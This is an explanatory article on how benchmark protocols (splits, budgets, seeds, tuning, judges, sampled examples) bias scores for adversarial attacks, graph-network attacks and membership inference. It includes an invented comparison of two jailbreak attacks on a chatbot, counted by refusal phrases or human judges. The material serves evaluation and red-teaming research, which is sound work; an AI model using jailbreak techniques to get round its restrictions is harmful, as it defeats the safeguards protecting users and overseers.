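# Reproducible protocols for adversarial machine-learning benchmarks: splits, query budgets, seeds and tuning reports

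## What an attack benchmark measures and how its protocol can mislead

An adversarial benchmark is an experiment that compares attacks on machine-learning systems, or defences against those attacks, under stated conditions. It ends in a table of scores, and from the table readers take a ranking. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers five kinds of attack that such experiments compare:

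- An **adversarial example** is an altered input that makes a trained model err. A few changes to the image of a stop sign, for instance, can make a vision system take it for a speed limit.
- **Poisoning** happens earlier. The attacker interferes with training, often by slipping bad records into the training data.
- **Model extraction** recovers details of a model that its owner keeps private. Typically the attacker sends the target model many inputs and trains a copy, the surrogate, on the answers.
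- **Membership inference** tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data.
- A **jailbreak** is a prompt that gets round the restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its refusals.

Benchmarks usually score altered inputs and jailbreaks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that count as achieved under a stated rule. They more often score model extraction by fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and target models give the same answer.

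Each of these numbers depends on both the attack and the protocol, which is everything in the experiment except the method under test. NIST says that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested how the treatment of impossible records changes attack results. It attacked models that flag fraud and bad loans, keeping the data, the model, the permitted size of change and the random seed fixed. A loan record is impossible if, say, the monthly instalment does not follow from the amount, the interest rate and the term. In one protocol, the attack ran freely and a filter then removed the impossible records. On loans from Lending Club, an average of 3.7 successful attacks survived, a figure that would by itself make the model look nearly safe. In another protocol, the attack recomputed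 the instalment after each of its ten steps, and 2,071 valid attacks succeeded. Barring the attack from changing fields that a borrower cannot edit, such as credit-bureau records, raised the count further, to 2,832, because every altered record was now valid.

Filtering can also change how the models rank. On a dataset of online payments, Zeng and colleagues compared three detectors under an attack that needs no access to a model's internals. Without the filter, a neural network held up best and XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, did worst. With the filter, they swapped places. But on the paper's measure of how well a detector picks out rare frauds, the network scored 0.432 after filtering, almost the same as its 0.433 on unattacked data. The filtered ranking therefore probably reflects the detectors' ordinary performance and has little to do with robustness.

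### The parts of a protocol

A benchmark has to settle at least nine things besides the methods themselves.

| Part | What the benchmark should fix and report |
|---|---|
| Data and splits | Which records train the target, which serve for tuning, which for testing, and which the attacker may send as queries |
| Attacked examples | Which test items the attacks must change, and the rule for choosing them |
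| Attacker's access | What the attacker sees (weights, confidence scores, bare labels, training data) and what the attacker can alter |
| Budget | The largest permitted change to an input, the number of calls to the target, the computing time |
| Seeds | The numbers that start the random generators, and how many of them |
| Tuning | The settings that researchers tried for every attack, defence and target, and the data they used to choose |
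| Judge | The person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded |
| Aggregation | The step from single outcomes to a score, such as an average or the best of several attempts |
| Code | The implementation, its version and the way it prepares inputs |

*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls for a similar set of requirements to prevent "protocol-induced bias". This is a useful term for any systematic difference between reported scores that comes from the protocol and not from the methods.

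The line between method and protocol is not always clear. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points out that some attacks on image classifiers restart several times or search over their own settings. The inventor of such an attack may see the restarts as part of the method, while a rival whose attack starts only once will see them as extra budget. Either view is defensible, but benchmark designers have to pick one and count the attack's budget accordingly.

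### Noise and bias

Noise is the part of a score that differs from run to run. Bias is the part that stays when somebody repeats the run. For a method *m* under a protocol *p*, one can write

reported score = *T*(*m*) + *b*(*m*, *p*) + *e*

where *T* is the quantity that the claim is about, *b* is the bias and *e* is noise that averages out to zero. *T* has no value until someone has said which attacker and which system the claim concerns; Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call it the estimand. Averaging over *n* independent runs shrinks the typical size of the noise by a factor of √*n*. It does nothing to *b*.

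The fraud experiments contain an example of each. On card payments, the neural network scored 0.683 before any attack, with a standard deviation of 0.189 over three seeds. Only 0.17% of the payments are frauds, and Zeng and colleagues kept a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that. This leaves about ten frauds in the test set, so placing one more or one fewer correctly changes the score a lot. More seeds and more data would help. On the Lending Club loans, the attacked network's score agrees across the seeds to the third decimal, but the counts of valid attacks under the two protocols differ by a factor of more than 700, and more seeds would not close that gap.

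A bias that raises or lowers two methods' scores equally doesn't affect the difference between them. For example, if a lenient judge adds four points to every attack's success rate, the target looks less safe than it is, which matters to its owner, but the ranking of the attacks stays the same. A bias that differs between methods changes the difference between their scores and can change their ranking.

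Protocol choices probably rarely bias every method's score by exactly the same amount. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares on a surrogate model and then tries on the target. When the attacker could shift each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, PGD, a standard attack, succeeded 6.2% of the time on average, and the best of the attacks designed for transfer reached 71.9%. With a limit of 4 levels, the strongest attack reached only 14.3%. The tighter limit lowered every method's score, but it also cut the largest lead over PGD from more than 65 points to at most 14.3. Neither limit is wrong, because they describe different attackers, but a paper that reports only the looser one reports a far larger advance.

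A more lopsided case comes from facial privacy, where software alters a photograph so that face recognition fails. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) compared how the evaluations of thirteen such methods prepare the photograph before recognition, and found that they differ. Only the earliest method aligns the face (brings it into a standard position). It is also the only one whose result the protocol understates, by 25.2 percentage points.

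### What a common protocol can and cannot repair

The natural remedy is to run all the methods under one protocol. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, recommends treating a baseline the same way as the new method, including tuning. This prevents the familiar abuse of tuning a new attack for weeks and running the older one on its default settings. In the formula, *p* is now the same for both methods, but *b*(*m*, *p*) also depends on *m*, so identical conditions can still suit one method better.

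Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of this in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. In more than 453,000 experiments, they re-ran seven attacks on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network from their features and links. They used the same splits for every attack and tuned target and surrogate models over the same range of settings. On homophilic graphs, where linked nodes tend to share a label, an attack named Nettack had the best average rank, 1.64. On heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes often have different labels, its average rank was 5.48, second worst of the seven. A deliberately naive attack that uses no gradients and no surrogate improved from an average rank of 6.27 on homophilic graphs to 2.33 on heterophilic ones. A benchmark limited to citation networks, which tend to be homophilic, would therefore have ranked Nettack first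 and the naive attack near the bottom, even if it tested every attack under the same conditions.

The choice of target matters in the same way. One of the seven, PR-BCD, computes its changes on a surrogate graph convolutional network. It beat Nettack in 10 of 15 settings when the target was also a graph convolutional network, but lost its lead over a simpler gradient attack on three other types of network.

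Comparing attacks at equal budgets can also mislead, because their ranking can change with the budget. In one of the extraction experiments by Zhao and colleagues, on a graph of computer products, an attack that generates its own inputs reached 67.5% fidelity at the smallest budget, while an attack that uses real data reached 38.4%. At the largest budget, the first attack reached 55.8% and the second 83.7%. This reversal is suggestive at best, since the experiment used three seeds and the 55.8% result had a standard deviation of 28 points, but a benchmark with a single budget could not have shown it.

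So a shared protocol needs variety, at least in the parts that plausibly favour one kind of method. It also needs separate results for each condition, because a single average over all the graphs would have hidden Nettack's weakness.

### Repeating a result and comparing fairly

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) collects definitions of "reproducible" that contradict one another. In the same year, the computing society ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when another team obtains it with the original code and data, and "replicated" when that team uses materials it developed independently.

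Neither word covers whether one method is better than another, which is what a benchmark is meant to determine. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, treat that as a separate topic, model selection. It was the main concern of 19.8% of the 101 papers they reviewed, more than any other topic.

A result can be exactly reproducible and still be a misleading comparison. Raff and colleagues cite metric learning, where researchers train models to judge how similar two items are. Papers there proposed new training methods but also used newer network layers and optimisers than the older baselines did. This made the improvements look misleadingly large, and rerunning the code would have reproduced them. Cinà and colleagues found something similar in attack software. On one image dataset, an attack called APGD scored 90.9% for closeness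 to the best known result when they ran it from one code library, and 26% from another. The lower score is also reproducible, so a new attack that beats it may have beaten little more than a poor implementation of APGD.

Shared code can spread a doubtful choice. According to *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, ten of the thirteen facial-privacy methods are evaluated with the same four thresholds. The same values, to six decimals, appear in seven later code bases. None of the papers in this chain of reuse explains where the values came from.

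### An invented example

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two jailbreaks with success rates of 0.65 and 0.40 and ask what we can conclude from the difference. Some invented details show how such a gap can be misleading.

The paper on attack A tests it on 200 harmful requests to a chatbot, with five attempts per request. It counts a request as a success if any of the five replies lacks the usual phrases of refusal, and it reports 130 successes, or 65%. The paper on attack B uses 175 of the same requests, with one attempt at each. People judge the replies, and the paper reports 70 successes, or 40%. Fifty settings of attack A were tried before the test, and one setting of attack B.

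A third team now moves both attacks to a common protocol, one part at a time.

| Change | Attack A | Attack B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: each paper's own protocol | 130 of 200 (65%) | 70 of 175 (40%) | 25 |
| Attacked examples: drop 25 requests that the chatbot answers without any attack | 105 of 175 (60%) | 70 of 175 (40%) | 20 |
| Budget and aggregation: one attempt in place of the best of five | 84 of 175 (48%) | 70 of 175 (40%) | 8 |
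| Judge: people in place of the search for refusal phrases | 77 of 175 (44%) | 70 of 175 (40%) | 4 |
| Tuning: fifty settings for B too, with the choice made on other requests | 77 of 175 (44%) | 75 of 175 (43%) | 1 |

The easy requests account for 5 points of the original gap, the extra attempts for 12, the judge for 4 and the tuning for 3, which leaves one point. With 175 requests, each rate has a standard error of nearly 4 points from the choice of requests alone, so the remaining point is not evidence that either attack is stronger. The code from the two original papers may still reproduce their rates of 65% and 40% on every run.

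The shares depend somewhat on the order of the steps. If the team first cuts the attempts to one, A keeps its 25 easy successes and 84 others, which makes 109 of 200, or 54.5%. The attempts then account for 10.5 points and the easy requests for 6.5. The total is the same, but a published breakdown should state the order.

The number of attempts allowed by the common protocol also favours one attack. Suppose A rewrites its prompt at random on each attempt, while B always sends the same prompt and gets the same reply from the chatbot. If the team had allowed each attack five attempts, B would have stayed at 43%, but A might have reached 55%. The right figure for A depends on how many attempts a real attacker gets before the service blocks the account.

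## Fixed public splits and the choice of attacked examples

A split assigns each record in a dataset to one purpose. Zhao and colleagues fix four sets per dataset in their model extraction benchmark, and the sets share no records. The target model's owner trains it on the training set and uses the validation set for decisions such as when to stop training. The test set is used for the final scores, and the query set contains the inputs that an attacker may send to the target.

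When two of these sets overlap, scores tend to be too high. A target that has trained on some of the test records looks more accurate than it will be on new ones. Researchers who choose settings on test records get settings that happen to suit those records, a selection bias that a good tuning report exposes. An attacker who may query the target's training records has data that most outsiders lack. Even a split without overlap can reveal which records were in the training data or how old they are.

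Overlap between the query and test sets inflates measured fidelity. Suppose a surrogate agrees with its target on 95% of the queries it trained on and 80% of all other inputs. If 30% of the test inputs were also used as queries, measured fidelity is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80% = 84.5%, compared with 80% on fresh inputs. An attack that generates its own inputs never queries the target with test records, so its score isn't inflated and the overlap can change how attacks rank.

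On a graph, a split doesn't fully separate the test nodes from training. Ngo and colleagues follow a common practice in node classification of training the model on the whole graph without the labels of the validation and test nodes. The features and links of a test node therefore influence training. An attacker who adds a link to that node before training changes the model under attack, even though no labels leak between the sets.

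### Testing attacks on the same examples

A public test set also lets two teams attack the same examples, which sharpens the comparison. Let *A* and *B* be the success rates of two attacks on the same *n* examples. Then

Var(*A* − *B*) = (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>) / *n*

where σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub> are the standard deviations of single outcomes (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and ρ is the correlation between the two attacks' outcomes on the same example. Some examples are easy for almost any attack and others are hard, so ρ is usually positive. If each attack had its own random sample, ρ would be zero.

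With 1,000 examples and success rates near 50%, each σ is about 0.5. If ρ = 0, the variance is 0.5/1,000 and the standard error, its square root, is about 2.2 points. If ρ = 0.8, the variance is 0.1/1,000 and the standard error is 1.0 point. Separate samples would need 5,000 examples per attack to reach the same standard error. A 3-point lead could easily be luck when ρ = 0, but is hard to dismiss when ρ = 0.8.

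At ρ = 0.8 the two attacks agree on about 900 of the 1,000 examples, so the difference between their success rates comes from the other 100 or so. Readers can count those only if both papers publish the outcome for every example, because the two success rates alone don't determine ρ.

If two attacks tend to succeed on different examples, ρ is negative, and testing both on the same examples makes the measured difference between them noisier than testing them on separate samples. The formula also treats the target model as fixed, so it accounts for variation from the choice of attacked examples but not from the target's training run or data split.

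### One public split or several

A single public split lets readers compare scores across papers, which they often can't do otherwise. According to Ngo and colleagues, the papers that introduced the graph attacks Nettack and PGD each averaged results over five random splits but did not publish the splits. Zhao and colleagues make the same complaint about private splits in model extraction. *Graph as a feature* (2024), a paper on node classification, adds that small differences in splits, features and settings make it hard to tell whether a better score comes from the architecture or the set-up.

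The case against using a single split is older. By 2018, researchers had tested a series of new graph networks on the same split of three citation graphs. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) argued that this practice favours "the model that overfits the most". They ran four models on the customary split and on another random split with the same set sizes. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

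| Model | Cora, customary | Cora, other | CiteSeer, customary | CiteSeer, other | PubMed, customary | PubMed, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE (max pooling) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The best model changes between the two splits on all three graphs. On Cora, GAT leads the simpler graph convolutional network (GCN) by 0.9 points on one split and trails it by 1.1 on the other. Over 100 random splits, with 20 training runs on each, the two models average 81.8% and 81.5%, so neither lead meant much. Shchur and colleagues call the new ranking completely different, which slightly overstates the change, since GraphSAGE came last on Cora and CiteSeer on both splits. Still, GAT was the best model on two of the three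 graphs on the customary split, while GCN had the best average rank over all the splits and eight datasets.

The PubMed columns also support fixing the split. GCN scores 79.0% on one split and 69.5% on the other. Researchers who tested a new model on the easier split and copied an older model's score from the harder one could report a gain of 9.5 points even if the new model were no better.

These older results are about accuracy without an attacker. Attack results probably depend on the split at least as much, because the split determines both the target model researchers train and the nodes they can attack.

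A benchmark can meet both demands by publishing several fixed splits and asking every team to use all of them. Readers can then compare papers directly and see whether a lead holds across splits. Ngo and colleagues use five such splits, each with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They choose the target's settings separately for each split. Shchur and colleagues had instead picked one configuration per model by its average accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer over all 100 splits. This separates tuning from testing less cleanly, because a test node in one split is a training or validation node in others.

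When each test set contains 80% of a graph's nodes, two random splits share about four fifths of their test nodes, so a standard error that treats five such splits as independent experiments will be too small. Researchers who keep reusing the same five public splits can also gradually overfit their methods to them, though this is harder than overfitting to a single split.

### The 2026 re-evaluation of graph attacks

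The re-evaluation by Ngo and colleagues is the largest test so far of how much such choices matter for attacks on graph networks. It covers six graphs: three homophilic citation networks, two heterophilic networks of Wikipedia pages and one large citation network with 169,343 nodes. It tests seven attacks against four undefended and nine defended types of target.

In each split, the researchers train the target with every combination of settings in a grid and keep the combination with the best accuracy on clean validation data. For a GCN target, the grid has 2,187 combinations. They train the target three times with the chosen settings, and each time they select 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly. Each attack may change between one and five links per node. For evasion attacks, the trained target classifies the altered graph. For poisoning attacks, the researchers first retrain the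 target on the altered graph. Five splits, three runs and 50 nodes give 750 outcomes for each reported rate.

The paper reports a total of 453,461 experiments, counting each training of a target as one. This is slightly too high because the subtotal for choosing settings includes the column that lists the number of combinations. Without that column, the total is about 439,000. More than three quarters of those runs went into choosing settings.

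The protocol did not scale to the large network, where only three attacks and two types of target finished within the 120-hour limit, and on only one split. The SGA attack, which searches only a small neighbourhood of the attacked node, had the highest success rate at every budget.

The 750 outcomes behind a rate are not independent either, since each trained target contributes 50 of them. With one changed link on PubMed, four of the poisoning attacks on GIN, another type of graph network, succeeded between 32.0% and 34.4% of the time, with standard deviations of 20 to 24 points between runs. The random choice of 50 nodes would by itself produce a standard deviation of less than 7 points, so most of the spread probably comes from the split and the training run. If some trained targets were easy for all four attacks and others hard for all four, the differences between the attacks vary much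 less between runs than these figures suggest. Readers can't check this because the published tables give only a separate standard deviation for each attack.

### Which nodes to attack

Attacking every test node would take too long for most of these methods, so researchers pick a sample. Most studies of targeted attacks on graphs copy the Nettack paper's choice, which relies on the classification margin (the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class). A small margin means the model is barely right. Ngo and colleagues add two groups based on degree, the number of links a node has.

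| Group of correctly classified nodes | Customary sample of 40 | Ngo and colleagues' sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest margin | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest margin | 10 | 10 |
| Highest degree | none | 10 |
| Lowest degree | none | 10 |
| Random | 20 | 10 |

A node's degree matters because a graph network combines information from the node's neighbours, and one false neighbour among thirty has less influence than one among two. On the three citation networks, poisoning attacks on the high-degree group succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even though the targets had no defence. Under evasion by three of the strongest attacks, Cora nodes with one link failed 88% of the time, those with eight links 50% and those with fourteen links 6%. The decline isn't smooth, and the rates for degrees above eight have very large standard deviations.

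The mix of nodes in a sample can change the average success rate even when the attack and the target stay the same. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of high-degree nodes and 60% of all others. Its average is 60% on a sample without high-degree nodes, but 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% on a sample where they make up a fifth.

Taking node degree into account when choosing which nodes to attack lowered success rates by 9.80 points on average, apparently compared with the customary 40 nodes. The drop was about 7 points on Cora, 7.5 on CiteSeer and 15 on PubMed.

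Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations which ignore degree overstate how effective attacks are and how fragile graph networks are. This holds for well-connected nodes, but the new sample gives those nodes much more weight than their share of the graph. The ten best-connected nodes are about one in 270 of Cora's nodes, but they have a weight of one in five in the sample. In the invented case, a graph with 2% high-degree nodes would have a true average of 59%, which is much closer to the result of the sample that left them out. The heavier weight makes sense if the nodes worth attacking are hubs, such as the busiest accounts in a payment network, but not if the evaluation is about the average node of a sparse graph.

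The share of high-degree nodes in the sample can also change which attack scores higher. Suppose a second attack succeeds on 40% of high-degree nodes and 50% of the others. It trails the first attack by 10 points if the sample contains no high-degree nodes, ties when they make up a quarter, and wins when they make up more. In the actual experiments, the choice of nodes had little effect on the ranking, moving no attack's average rank by more than 1.67 places out of seven and most by less than one, because nearly all the attacks did worse on high-degree nodes. The customary sample is therefore more reliable for comparing attacks than for measuring how vulnerable a network is.

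The best report gives each group's success rate and its share of the graph. Readers can then compute the average for the nodes they care about by weighting each group's rate by its share of those nodes. The report should also list the attacked nodes, since another team can't repeat an attack on "ten random nodes" without knowing which ones they were.

### Attacking only correctly classified nodes

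The target classified all 50 nodes correctly before the attack. Choosing only such nodes is sensible, because an attacker gains nothing from causing an error that was already there, but it leaves the target's ordinary accuracy out of the score. Suppose one model classifies 80% of nodes correctly and an attack flips a quarter of those, while another classifies 40% correctly and an attack flips a tenth of those. The second model has the lower attack success rate, 10% against 25%, but after the attack it classifies only 36% of nodes correctly, compared with 60% for the first.

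GNNGuard, a defence that cuts links between dissimilar nodes, came close to this extreme. On the citation networks it was the best defence, with average misclassification rates of 5.01% under evasion and 5.92% under poisoning when attacks could change one link. On Chameleon, one of the Wikipedia networks, every attack scored 0% against it at every budget. Ngo and colleagues explain that GNNGuard had removed all the links in that graph. An attack on links cannot hurt such a model, but the model no longer benefits from the graph. The attack success rate doesn't measure that loss, so a benchmark also needs to report accuracy without an attack.

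The rule also makes defences harder to compare than attacks. Two attacks on the same trained target can use the same 50 nodes, but two targets classify different nodes correctly and have different margins, so each has its own sample. A benchmark could make the comparison paired by attacking only the nodes that every target classifies correctly, but this would leave out many difficult nodes.

In poisoning tests, the researchers choose nodes that the first trained target classifies correctly and then retrain it on the altered graph. Retraining can flip the prediction for a node with a tiny margin even if the graph is unchanged, and ten of the 50 nodes were chosen because their margins are the smallest. On Squirrel, the other Wikipedia network, Nettack with one changed link succeeded against the defence RUNG on 0.27% of nodes under evasion and 6.53% under poisoning. Some of that increase may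 come from retraining rather than the attack. Retraining on the clean graph and counting the flips would show how much.

### Tuned and untuned targets

Attack papers often use a target with fixed settings, although an owner would normally tune a model before deploying it. Ngo and colleagues ran their attacks on both kinds of target. The most striking change came when SGA poisoned GIN on Cora and CiteSeer, where its success rate, averaged over the five budgets, was 15.27 points higher against the tuned target. With PubMed included, the average increase was 12.3 points. Across all attacks, targets and graphs, tuning changed the success rate by an average of 5.19 points in either direction.

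Tuning sometimes made targets harder to attack. On PubMed, it cut Nettack's success in poisoning GraphSAGE by up to 18.5 points. Tuning also affected the ranking of attacks more than the choice of nodes did. Against GIN and GraphSAGE, it made the study's deliberately naive attack lose 9.15 points on average and fall 2.74 places. A benchmark that skips tuning can therefore make a weak attack look competitive, and changing the nodes or splits will not reveal the problem.

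### How well the naive attack really did

For each change, the naive attack, L¹D-RND, adds or removes a link with equal probability. When adding, it takes a random sample of nodes not linked to the attacked node and links the attacked node to the best-connected one. When removing, it cuts the attacked node's link to a neighbour whose surroundings have large feature values. Although crude, the attack had the highest success rate against defended targets in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings.

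Ngo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the progress claimed for more elaborate attacks. But the 45 settings combine three citation networks and five budgets with only three of the nine defences. The detailed results are consistent with these being GARNET, GNNGuard and GRAND, and 13 of the naive attack's 19 leads were against GRAND. Against three other defences (ElasticGNN, GCN-Jaccard and RobustGCN), the naive attack came last in every setting on these graphs. The result shows that a paper claiming a strong attack on GRAND should include a baseline that takes this little compute, but not how an attack designed against GRAND would have done, because most of the rival attacks computed their changes on an undefended surrogate.

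### Errors in the published protocol

A protocol is reproducible only if its description is correct, and this one contains several mistakes. In the pseudocode for the main experiment, the success indicator equals 1 when the target's prediction matches the true label. As printed, the "success rate" would be the share of nodes that survive the attack, and a team that implemented it literally would get a reversed ranking. The text defines success as a changed prediction, and the tables clearly use that definition, because Nettack's rate against GCN on Cora rises from 29.6% with one changed link to 63.7% with five, while the share of surviving nodes should fall.

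The number of defences is eight in the abstract, nine in the main text and six in parts of the appendix. The paper lists nine models, but not all of them ran on every graph. The text describes the same grid of settings for targets and surrogates, but the appendix lists 2,187 combinations for a GCN target and 243 for a GCN surrogate. One summary table gives rates in percent but some standard deviations as fractions, so 4.33 points appears as 0.04.

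Some of the results look doubtful. Two attacks, FGA and PGD, score exactly 0% against the defence NoisyGNN on PubMed at all five budgets, while Nettack reaches 60.5%. The zeros seem more likely to come from failed runs than from perfect robustness, and they lower the average score that makes NoisyGNN look strong on that graph.

The potentially most serious error is in the pseudocode for choosing settings, which passes the test nodes to the training function, whereas the main procedure passes the validation nodes. If the code did the same and used those nodes to decide when to stop training, the test set would have influenced every target model. This is probably a misprint, since according to the text only training and validation data were used. Another team can check this with the released code, splits and settings.

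## Splits that give away the answer in membership inference and malware detection

A membership inference attack scores every record, and a benchmark measures how well the scores separate members, the records that the target model trained on, from non-members. The most common measure, AUC, is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Another measure is the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members that the attack correctly flags, at a fixed low false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. At an FPR of 1%, for example, guessing gives a TPR of 1%.

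These chance levels hold only if members and non-members differ only in whether the model trained on them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme counterexample. If every training document opened with the same odd phrase and no other document did, a search for the phrase would find nearly all the members, even if the model had memorised nothing.

With a small model, researchers can meet the condition by shuffling the records and training on half of them. Few can afford to train a large language model, so from 2023 many took a released model and collected members and non-members afterwards. The members were usually old texts from a source that the developer had probably used, and the non-members were texts from the same source published after the training data's cutoff date. The two groups therefore differ in age as well as membership, and an attack that detects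 only age can get a high score.

### Attacks that never see the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much such differences give away. Their blind baseline works as follows:

1. Keep the dataset's labels (member or non-member) and set the target model aside.
2. Reduce each text to simple features, such as the words or dates in it.
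3. Train a classifier to predict the label from 80% of the texts, and test it on the other 20%.
4. Compute the AUC, or the TPR at the same low FPR that the published attack used.
5. Compare the result with chance and with the published attack.

Members of WikiMIA, a dataset of Wikipedia pages about events, can often be identified without a classifier. Labeling a text as a member if it mentions no date from 2023 or later catches 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate. The best published attack, which had access to a model, caught 43.2%, and a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%.

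| Dataset | Members / non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Event pages from before 2017 / from 2023 on | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised / books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Pages from before March 2020 / after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 / from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
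| arXiv, all months | Papers from before March 2023 / from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month | Papers from February 2023 / from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions / captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Books that Project Gutenberg added before February 2019 / later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

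Three of the blind classifier's eight leads over published attacks are under one percentage point, and the two "Temporal" datasets were built to show that age differences help attacks. On BookMIA, the blind AUC falls to 0.803, below the published attack, when no author appears in both the training and the test texts. But how far the blind classifier beats chance matters more than whether it beats the attack. If it reaches an AUC of 0.8 without access to the model, a similar score from an attack that uses the model is no evidence of memorisation. The blind score doesn't show that the attack fails, either, because the blind classifier learns from labelled examples and many of the attacks don't use them.

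Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (*SoK*, 2024) ran a similar test at the same time on six datasets, two of them from earlier work by Meeus. Word counts alone gave an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on BookMIA and between 0.60 and 0.69 on three sets of papers and forum posts. The sixth set, the Gutenberg books, shows how hard it is to remove a difference between members and non-members afterwards. Its creators had matched the two groups by year of first publication, but Project Gutenberg had since changed the standard text at the start and end of its files, and the blind AUC was nearly perfect. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89, partly because the books added later contain fewer old spellings and racial slurs.

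LAION-MI has a less visible flaw. Its non-members have captions translated into English from other languages, and they were chosen so that a classifier could hardly tell them from the members on average. But the translation software never produces certain characters, such as non-breaking spaces, so a caption that contains one is almost certainly a member. Few captions do, so the flaw shows up in the TPR at 1% FPR, but a check of the average could easily miss it.

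### Newer benchmarks

These 2024 findings concern models that are now old, but several newer benchmarks have the same fault. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, December 2025) extended the blind test to images, using features such as colour histograms and texture patterns. The table gives AUCs.

| Benchmark | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 (text) | 0.998 | 0.999 |
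| WikiMIA-hard (text) | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| VL-MIA-Text, 32 tokens | 0.962 | 0.849 |
| VL-MIA-Text, 64 tokens | 0.993 | 0.955 |
| VL-MIA-Flickr (images) | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA-Flickr-2k (images) | 0.740 | 0.986 |
| VL-MIA-DALL-E (images) | 0.840 | 0.999 |

The published attacks still score higher than the blind baselines on WikiMIA-hard and VL-MIA-Text. On WikiMIA-hard, the blind score is fairly close to chance, so part of the attack's score of 0.640 may well come from the model. On VL-MIA-Text, the blind scores are so high that the attacks' advantage is hard to interpret.

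Emelyanov and colleagues found LAION-MI mostly unaffected, with a blind TPR of 1.1% at 1% FPR using its images. Das and colleagues, however, had reached 8.9% using the captions. A blind score near chance therefore rules out only the differences that the chosen features can capture.

A stricter check runs the attack itself on a model that trained on neither group. Maini and Suri did this in the ICLR blog post *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, which re-examined an attack that had been tested on patents from before and after a cutoff. They ran the attack on recent and older Wikipedia pages, none of which the three target models had trained on. The AUC should have been 0.5, but it was between 0.64 and 0.69. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar check as a standard step. It keeps the data and labels, replaces the target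 with a model trained on entirely different data, and counts only the accuracy above what the attack achieves on that model. This catches any difference that the attack can exploit, but it requires a second model known never to have trained on the data.

### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is a random split made before training. The Pile, a public text collection, has such a split, and researchers can attack models trained on its training part, such as Pythia. Meeus and colleagues got blind AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven parts of the Pile. They also ran eleven attacks on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a lightly filtered version of the split, and no attack exceeded an AUC of 0.54. Some of these attacks had scored far higher on datasets collected after training.

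A developer has to plan such a split and publish it, which few do. Text on the web is also often repeated. In the Pile, an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia non-members also occur in the training data, and for code from GitHub the figure is 76.9%. This overlap makes it unclear what "non-member" means. Removing the non-members that overlap most undoes the randomisation, because only unusual non-members remain while the members are unchanged. After strict filtering, the blind AUC rose as high as 0.86. Wang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, which nobody can do for a model that already exists.

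Wang and colleagues avoid this problem for open models by splitting the data at a point during training. Developers shuffle the training data, so the texts used before any given point and those used after it are random samples from the same collection. They took Pythia models at step 97,000 of 143,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data, and used texts from before that step as members and texts from after it as non-members. Blind attacks had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. Six attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above chance. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the test would often have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

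This method needs the saved intermediate model and the exact order of the training data. The poor results also apply only to attacks that need fairly little compute. Wang and colleagues note that a stronger kind of attack, which trains many reference models for comparison, can succeed even on pre-training data. A sound split doesn't make verdicts on individual records reliable either. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that the records one strong attack flags at very low false-positive rates vary a lot between runs.

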